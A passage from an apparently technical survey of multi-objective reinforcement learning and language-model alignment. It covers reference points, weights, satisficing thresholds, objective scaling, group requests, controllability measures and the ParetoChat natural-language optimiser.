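*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this vector both as the weights in a weighted sum and as a target for the average rewards. Training penalises the squared distance between the average rewards and the vector once it exceeds a tolerance. As in goal programming, exceeding the target counts as an error, although the weighted sum still favours higher rewards. The vector's entries must add up to 1, so a user can't ask for 0.9 on both humour and helpfulness.

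They measured controllability by checking whether the trade-offs in the rewards were in the same order as the preferences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their model scored 1.00 on both pairs of rewards, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), a method from 2024, scored 0.78 and 0.91. But separate models trained for each preference also scored 1.00 on both pairs, and the measure doesn't account for how close the rewards come to the target. The new model had a clearer advantage in hypervolume. It scored 14.2 on the first pair and 10.2 on the second, while the other methods scored at most 6.8 and 9.3.

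RiC makes fuller use of target levels by converting the user's preference into a desired value for each reward and writing these values into the prompt. The model trains on examples labelled with the rewards they earned, so it learns to imitate responses at a given level rather than to find better ones. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found that RiC's results collapsed when they scored its responses with reward models not used in training.

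Their own system, MAESTRO, uses only weights. The prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the reward is the corresponding weighted sum. During training, an adversary keeps shifting the mix of preferences towards those on which the model currently performs worst. Asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed some with all the weight on helpfulness, added advice about licences and local laws with equal weights, and refused to answer with all the weight on harmlessness.

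MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives that Lee and colleagues tested. Training took 9 GPU hours, compared with 19 for the alternative that needed the fewest and 102 for training eleven separate models.

Language models generate text partly at random, so in principle the Pareto front of their average rewards is convex, and weighted sums can work well. But a weighted sum gives the same score to a model that always answers carefully and one that alternates between reckless answers and refusals, if their average rewards are the same.

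*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) also represents preferences as weights, but uses a small portfolio of models instead of one. The table shows where each method uses target levels and weights.

| Method | Target levels | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reference reward for each prompt | None |
| Maura-Rivero and colleagues | Threshold | Extra penalty below the threshold |
| He and Maghsudi | None | Calculated during training |
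| RiC | Reward values in the prompt | Converted into those values |
| He and colleagues | User's preference vector | The same vector |
| Lee and colleagues | None | User's preference vector |
| *Many Preferences, Few Policies* | None | User's preference vector |

### Stopping at the target

An achievement function still rewards improvement after the agent has reached every requested level. Another approach is to aim only for "good enough", which is closer to Simon's satisficing.

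*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets thresholds for all rewards except one. Its method, SITAlign, leaves the language model unchanged and guides its output during generation. For each likely next piece of text, SITAlign estimates the rewards of the finished response. It then favours pieces that raise the main reward, such as helpfulness, and gives weight to another reward only where its threshold might otherwise be missed. SITAlign approximates these weights to save time, so it can still miss a threshold.

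The researchers support the idea with a test of harmlessness, using a reward scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses with a reward of at least −12 to be harmless, which suggests there is little need to push the reward much higher. With a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign beat an earlier method based on weighted rewards by 22.3% on helpfulness, again according to GPT-4.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent that maximises none of the objectives. Instead, it receives a set of acceptable average totals. For example, a user might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each, and more fruit would not be better. To use an achievement function for this task, a designer would first have to restate the request as objectives on which more is always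 better.

The agent first finds a few policies whose average results surround an acceptable point. It needs three policies if there are two measures. At each step it can consider any action, even one that leads away from the target, because it can balance that action against others. It chooses among the actions at random, with probabilities that keep the average total acceptable, and then works out what it needs to achieve from the next state onwards. The method guarantees an acceptable average if one is possible, provided that the environment is finite, the agent has an accurate model of it, and the agent never returns to an earlier state.

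The main argument for stopping at a target is that the measures may be wrong. An agent that maximises a flawed measure tends to find the extreme actions for which the flaw matters most. The lists and the advice to see a therapist in the experiments by Wang and colleagues are mild examples. An agent with a modest target has many acceptable policies, and Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to make it safer, for example by having it stay close to how people usually do the task or avoid situations in which a malfunction could cause chaos. Even a random choice among acceptable actions may help, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. For this protection, the set of acceptable results needs an upper limit as well as a minimum, because an agent that maximises also meets the minimum.

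These safety benefits are still untested, because the paper's experiments measured only how quickly the agent could find its starting policies. The guarantee also covers only the average, so an agent asked for ten pieces of fruit could buy none half the time and twenty the other half. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the total less variable.

The argument for continuing past the target is that stopping there can forgo improvements in one objective that would not worsen any other. For the request (3, 3), an agent that stops at the target may choose the dominated policy E, which is less safe than B and no faster. If the measure of safety is reliable, this exposes people on the road to an avoidable risk. A threshold can also be too low. At the harmlessness level that *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* treats as sufficient, up to a tenth of responses may still be harmful,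 and a larger share of responses was harmless at higher rewards.

The better choice depends on how far above the target the measures remain reliable. The log-sigmoid is a compromise for measures that become less reliable gradually. When a reward is 3 points above its reference, a further gain counts for about a tenth as much as it would at the reference. The penalty for moving away from the original model can then outweigh the gain, so training may stop increasing that reward even though a higher reward would still raise the score.

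## 1980 to 2026: who sets the trade-off

In 1980, Wierzbicki wanted the person who has to decide to set the reference point, and modelled this person as the boss of an organisation. Wierzbicki concluded that the boss has full control, because moving the reference point is enough to obtain any Pareto optimal outcome. The staff's other choices also affect the result, but Wierzbicki called their influence secondary and left them to an optimisation specialist. Now, most Chebyshev algorithms set the reference point automatically, and developers usually set the reference levels in a language model's reward.

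The claim is largely true if the user keeps revising the reference point. But if the user makes only one request, the specialist's choices can decide the outcome, and some of those choices limit what any request can achieve.

### One request, two scales

Suppose the operator of the delivery agent asks for (4, 6), which is exactly what C provides. C's surpluses are then zero, and they stay zero if the engineer multiplies the surpluses on either objective by any positive number. Every other policy falls short on one objective, and its surplus there stays negative. Choosing the policy whose smallest surplus is largest therefore always selects C.

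Most requests don't match a policy so neatly. The table shows what happens for the request (3, 2) if the engineer triples the scale of speed.

| Policy | Surpluses | Smallest surplus, equal scales | Smallest surplus, speed tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 3, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 4 | 1 | 3 |
| D | −2, 8 | −2 | −6 |
| E | 3, 1 | 1 | 1 |

B and C both meet the request, so the request doesn't show which one the operator would prefer. The agent follows B when the scales are equal but switches to C when the scale on speed is tripled.

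Tripling the scale of speed makes the agent slower. C's speed surplus of 1 now counts as 3, so it no longer limits C's score. For the unattainable request (7, 8), however, the same change moves the result from C to the faster policy B. Changing the scale is therefore a poor way to express that speed matters more.

Engineers usually divide each surplus by the objective's range, from the nadir point to the ideal point, so that the units don't matter. In the delivery example both ranges are 9, so the scales stay equal. Now suppose D's safety is raised to 28 while its speed stays the same. The safety range grows to 27, which has the same effect as tripling the scale of speed. The request (3, 2) now leads to C instead of B, although neither policy has changed and D is still too slow to be chosen.

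An error in the estimated nadir point can do the same, and that point is hard to find with three or more objectives. Wierzbicki also allows ranges that cover all available options instead of only the Pareto optimal ones, which may give another scale. Later researchers treated the scales as part of the preference. *A classification of the weighting schemes in reference point procedures* (2009) compares nine ways of setting them. *On the Use of Preferential Weights in Interactive Reference Point Based Methods* (Miettinen, Eskelinen and colleagues, 2009) proposes a way to follow the user's wishes more closely.

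An operator who finds C too slow can offset the tripled scale by raising the speed request from 3 to 5, which makes the agent switch to B. But C already meets both requested levels, so a satisfied operator has no reason to ask again and may never learn that B exists. The extra alternatives in Wierzbicki's procedure don't reveal B either. C is about 4.1 units from the request, and raising each level in turn by that distance produces A and then C again.

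Users therefore have full control only if they ask again. Wierzbicki expected them to settle on an alternative soon, and the scale matters more the sooner they do.

Revising the request can fail altogether when ρ is positive. For example, if ρ = 0.05 and a change of units multiplies all speeds by 20, A beats C for every possible request. This is because C's smallest surplus is at most 5 higher than A's, while A's larger sum adds 5.75 to its score.

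### Who makes each choice

The scale is one of several choices that stand between a user's wishes and an agent's behaviour.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | Can a new reference point undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| List of objectives | Engineer, sometimes with the client | No |
| Reference point | User, developer or algorithm | Yes |
| Scales | Engineer or software | Yes if ρ is 0, otherwise within limits |
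| ρ | Engineer | Not for outcomes it puts out of reach |
| SER or ESR | Engineer | No |
| Permitted policies | Engineer | No |
| Final pick | User, or whoever ends the training | Yes, if the user can ask again |

A reference point can set a level only for something the agent measures. Hayes and colleagues describe an agent that controls city traffic, with total pollution as one objective. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school. Asking for less total pollution might not improve the air there, so the engineers have to split the objective into one for the whole area and one for places such as schools and hospitals, and then solve the new problem.

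The engineer has even more influence when the agent learns the objectives from human judgements. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that infers its rewards from comparisons between pairs of runs. A person may prefer one run, call the two equal, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. If many answers are "incomparable", the objectives may conflict strongly, or they may conflict mildly and the person may be quick to call runs incomparable. In the paper's model, the agent cannot distinguish these cases however much data it has, so the engineer has to assume a value for the person's sensitivity. If this value is too high, the learned rewards keep the right average across objectives but understate the differences between them.

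In the delivery example, assuming a sensitivity ten times too high would shrink the difference between each policy's two values to a tenth. A's (10, 1) would become (5.95, 5.05), and B's (6, 4) would become (5.1, 4.9). A would then appear to dominate B, and D would appear to dominate C, so no reference point could lead to either balanced policy. With three or more objectives, the comparisons can't identify the individual objectives, so there might be no learned "speed" value for which the operator could request a level.

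A reference point can't express the choice between SER and ESR either. Two commuters may request the same travel time, but if one has a flexible employer and the other pays a fine for every late arrival, as in an example by Hayes and colleagues, the first needs SER and the second ESR.

The permitted policies matter in a similar way. If the delivery agent may choose at random between A and D and the engineer has chosen SER, no request leads to B, because some mixture is better than B on both averages. An operator who dislikes reckless runs would have to persuade the engineer to change the criterion or forbid mixtures. Hayes and colleagues would forbid mixtures for a dam if one possible outcome is draining the reservoir onto a town, however good the average. They also expect patients to object to having their medicine chosen at random. In their recommended workflow, engineers settle these questions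 before choosing an algorithm.

### Before training, from a finished front, or by repeated revision

How much the user can correct also depends on when the user states a preference.

Fixing the preference before training takes the least computation, because the agent learns only one policy. It works well when the preference is known and stable. For example, if the objectives are quantities of goods to buy and sell on an open market, the prices provide the weights. But in most tasks the user has to commit to a trade-off before seeing which ones are achievable, and the engineer often has to guess on the user's behalf.

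Changing the trade-off then requires more training, during which the agent may behave badly or be out of service. This training can take considerable resources, as Lee and colleagues showed in tests with separately trained language models.

Choosing from a finished front lets the user see the real options before deciding. An operator who sees A, B, C and D with their values can pick B without knowing anything about scales or ρ, if the search has found B. Switching to another policy later requires no further training. Hayes and colleagues recommend preparing a set of policies for military purchasing, where a submarine may take more than ten years to build and governments change in the meantime. They warn that switching can still be expensive, because it may involve cancelling orders and retraining personnel.

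Keeping the objectives separate also makes decisions easier to question. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has knocked over a vase. With a single combined reward, the robot can report only that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would have removed almost all the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner may then decide that the robot's estimates were wrong because it overestimated the danger to the dog, or that its preferences were wrong because such a small risk would have been acceptable.

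Producing a complete front wastes computation on policies that nobody will use. With a search like IPRO's, the amount of computation can rise steeply with the number of objectives. The user also has to make sense of the result. Wierzbicki considered mapping the front reasonable for up to about three objectives and recommended repeated revision for more.

When the user revises a request repeatedly, the program computes only the outcomes the user asks about. The user can start with a vague idea and adjust it after seeing what is possible. As the Amsterdam route planner showed, this approach suits a solver that answers in seconds better than an agent that must train for each request. A preference-conditioned network avoids the wait, but its answers may be inaccurate.

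Human behaviour limits this arrangement too. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) draws on a 1997 review by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius, which found that people return to options they had rejected, make mistakes and often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied or just tired. Their final choice can also depend on where they started and which options they saw, so whoever designs the program's first suggestion can influence the result.

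*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) presents Active-MoSH, a system meant to keep users from stopping their search too early. Users can revise two bounds on each objective, one hard and one soft, and the system uses these bounds to learn which outcomes they are likely to prefer. A second component tests how robust the current choice is and searches for good regions the user has overlooked. In a study with AI-generated images, users decided more efficiently and felt more confident. Greater confidence is useful only if the choice is also better, since a confident user is less likely to revise a poor choice.

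### Several people with different requests

Wierzbicki's result about control concerns a single decision-maker. For simplicity, the 1980 paper treats a group of decision-makers as one and leaves negotiation between groups to later work.

Suppose a fleet manager asks for (6, 4), which B provides, and a safety officer asks for (4, 6), which C provides. The average of the two requests is (5, 5). B and C each fall one point short of it on one objective, so they tie, and the engineer who scales the objectives can decide between them. If the engineer has tripled the scale of speed, C's shortfall counts as 3 and B wins. Tripling the scale of safety instead would make C win.

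Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the manager asks for (10, 4) instead, the average becomes (7, 5) and B wins with equal scales. The officer can answer with (4, 10), which moves the average to (7, 7) and restores the tie, but then neither of them has asked for what they want.

The manager and the officer could instead use the higher of their two levels on each objective, which gives (6, 6). The highest score is then −2, so no policy satisfies them both. Both levels would have to drop by 2, to (4, 4), where B and C both qualify. They now know how much they have to give up, but they still have to choose between B and C.

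Hayes and colleagues suggest a loose test of fairness that could narrow such a choice. It sorts each policy's scores for the people involved from worst to best and adds them up one by one, keeping a running total. The test rules out a policy if another policy's running totals are never lower and at least one is higher. With the original requests, B scores 0 for the manager and −2 for the officer, and C scores the reverse, so both have running totals of −2 and −2. A and D each have totals of −5 and −8, and E has −3 and −4, so only B and C remain for the negotiation. The test assumes that a point of shortfall is equally bad for everyone.

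The levels can also be derived from data, so that nobody's personal preference enters directly. In 2007, Wierzbicki illustrated this with a company that ranks six divisions by profit, market share, trade with other divisions and local reputation. The level each division should reach is halfway between the average and the worst value, and the level it would ideally reach is halfway between the average and the best. The score is the smallest achievement plus a tenth of the sum of all the achievements (ρ = 0.1).

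When the averages include all six divisions, the Chinese division ranks second and the European one third. According to the paper, they change places if the averages include only the four Pareto optimal divisions, which makes the levels more demanding. But the European division's printed score of 0.335 doesn't use its smallest achievement. With that achievement, the paper's figures give about 0.29, so the Chinese division stays ahead with 0.31. At ρ = 0.08, switching the averages would make the two change places, while below about 0.065 the European division is ahead of the Chinese one with either set. Even a ranking intended to be objective therefore depends on which divisions are averaged and on ρ, a parameter that few managers would think to question.

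### Does the agent follow the preference?

The discussion so far assumes that the agent finds the policy with the highest score. A trained network may not find it, and can even behave the same way whatever preference it receives. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the usual measures of success would detect this.

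They compared three agents on versions of Tetris, Snake and a multiplayer battle game (MOBA), each with three objectives. The first agent, MOPPO, was a multi-objective form of PPO that received the preference weights as an input. The other two, ordinary PPO with a single reward and MOPPO without the weights as an input, couldn't respond to weights. They trained each agent 30 times on each game, selected the best run, and tested it with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights.

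For each objective, they then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between its weight and the return the agent earned on it. The correlation is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return, about 0 if there is no consistent relationship, and −1 if a higher weight always brings a lower return. MOPPO's results were as follows.

| Game | Correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | Combos 0.874, quick drops 0.733, rotation 0.695 |
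| Snake | Food −0.160, corpses −0.655, death 0.959 |
| MOBA | Death 0.520, experience 0.737, towers 0.056 |

In Tetris, the weights worked as intended on all three objectives. When de las Heras Molins and colleagues moved all the weight to rotation mid-game, the agent soon began rotating pieces much more often. In Snake, a higher weight on corpses coincided with a lower return for that objective. This couldn't happen with an exact optimiser of a weighted sum if the other two weights kept their proportions. The researchers suspect a problem with the reward design. In MOBA, the weight on towers had almost no effect.

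On the standard measures, however, ordinary PPO often did better than MOPPO. It had a higher hypervolume in MOBA (1.33 against 0.37) and Snake (1.17 against 1.02), and a higher expected utility in both games. In Tetris, MOPPO had the highest expected utility, but only slightly, at 5.82 against 5.71 for the better of the other two agents. Hypervolume does not depend on which weights led to which result. Expected utility does use the weights, but it assumes that every user gets the best result in the whole set, even if the network produced that result for a different preference.

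A third measure, cosine similarity, compares the direction of the weights with that of the returns. MOPPO scored higher than PPO by only 0.07 in Tetris and 0.06 in MOBA, and the two were equal in Snake. MOPPO's results were clearly more spread out in all three games. But researchers usually count wide gaps between solutions as a defect, and spread alone doesn't show whether the results match the preferences.

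The standard measures were still partly right, though, because control over an agent is worth little if the agent performs much worse. In MOBA, PPO's expected utility was 2.31 and MOPPO's only 1.69, even on the generous assumption that every user gets the best of MOPPO's results. On average, users with different preferences would have been better off with PPO, which ignored those preferences.

A high correlation also doesn't guarantee a useful choice. The weighted-sum delivery agent, which jumps from D to A and never offers B or C, would have a correlation of about 0.87 on both objectives, higher than most in the table.

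The study tested only weights, not reference points. Kaliszewski, in *Weight versus reference point multiple criteria decision making methods*, shows that reference-point methods can be technically reduced to weight methods, though they remain a different way of making decisions. This reduction doesn't show how well a network would learn to follow reference points. A test with reference points could also be stricter, because someone who requests a Pareto optimal outcome should in theory get that outcome, not just a change in the right direction.

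### Requests in ordinary language

Someone must choose an agent's settings, even if the agent follows them perfectly. At the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, Ceyhan built ParetoChat to spare managers this task. The user types a request such as "find a solution that balances both objectives equally". A language model turns the request into a scoring rule with specific parameters, which may be weights, a reference point, a strict order of priority or limits on the objectives. An ordinary optimiser finds the best solution under that rule, and the language model then presents the solution, explains the rule and asks for comments.

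In one conversation about cost and delivery time, the user asked for balance, and ParetoChat used equal weights to find a solution costing €9,000 with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user then asked for around 30 minutes. ParetoChat used a reference point and returned 34 minutes for €25,000, although a 30-minute solution existed for €100,000. Ceyhan considers this appropriate because the user had earlier asked for balance. But the user had named only a time, so the system had to decide how much weight to give to cost. When the user complained about the price and asked for something in between, ParetoChat found 35 minutes for €14,000.

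Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two established methods, NIMBUS and a reference-point method much like Wierzbicki's. In NIMBUS, the user looks at a solution and says which objectives should improve, which may get worse and which should stay as they are.

A second language-model agent played the user. A hidden formula represented its preferences, and the agent could learn about them only by submitting a solution and receiving its value. It could make up to 15 requests per session. The table shows the remaining gap to the best solution for this user, as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst Pareto optimal solutions. Each figure is an average over 30 sessions in which the hidden formula was a weighted sum.

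| Problem | Reference point | NIMBUS | ParetoChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | 1.6% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | 1.6% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Set partitioning, 2 objectives | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

ParetoChat did best on the simplest knapsack problem, but the reference-point method did clearly better with three or four objectives. When the hidden formula was based on squared distances from the ideal point instead, ParetoChat had the largest gap on all four problems, up to 3.4%. The reference-point method's gap never exceeded 1.2%.

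ParetoChat's advantage was that its user saw only five to seven solutions per session, compared with about 9 to 25 for the other methods. The number of requests was similar, but the other methods return several solutions at a time, so the user has more to read and more to choose from. When Ceyhan told the simulated user to make at least 15 requests, the user saw about 11 solutions, and ParetoChat's gap fell from 4.2% to 1.7% with three objectives and from 6.5% to 3.6% with four. With four objectives, the gap was still more than twice that of the reference-point method.

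The simulation doesn't test the main reason for building ParetoChat, which is that a manager might find ordinary language easier than entering a list of numbers. The simulated user is a language model, which can easily enter numbers. It also received an exact value for every solution, whereas people have to judge for themselves how much they like one.

Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on past data from the company, assigning hundreds of orders to couriers. The company's software accepts only weights and orders of priority, so this trial didn't involve reference points. In one city, the user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay:

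1. ParetoChat put 80% of the weight on delivery delay and returned a total delay of 288 minutes.
2. The user asked it to reduce the delay further and find the minimum. It used the same weights and returned the same solution.
3. The user repeated the request. ParetoChat raised the weight to 90%, which reduced the delay to 285 minutes but increased the couriers' travel time to the pickup points from 633 to 668 minutes.
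4. The user told it to use a strict order of priority. The delay stayed at 285 minutes, and the solution was otherwise no better than the previous one and worse on a third objective.

The user asked for a minimum, but the language model repeatedly translated this as a compromise. In the other city, almost the same request immediately led to a strict order of priority, so the user couldn't rely on the wording. A user who sets a reference point at least knows which numbers the optimiser receives.

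Ceyhan concludes that the system should always show its parameters so that users can correct them. In this case, the user who made the correction knew the name of the right method. A manager who uses ParetoChat because weights and priorities are hard to interpret may not notice when they are wrong.
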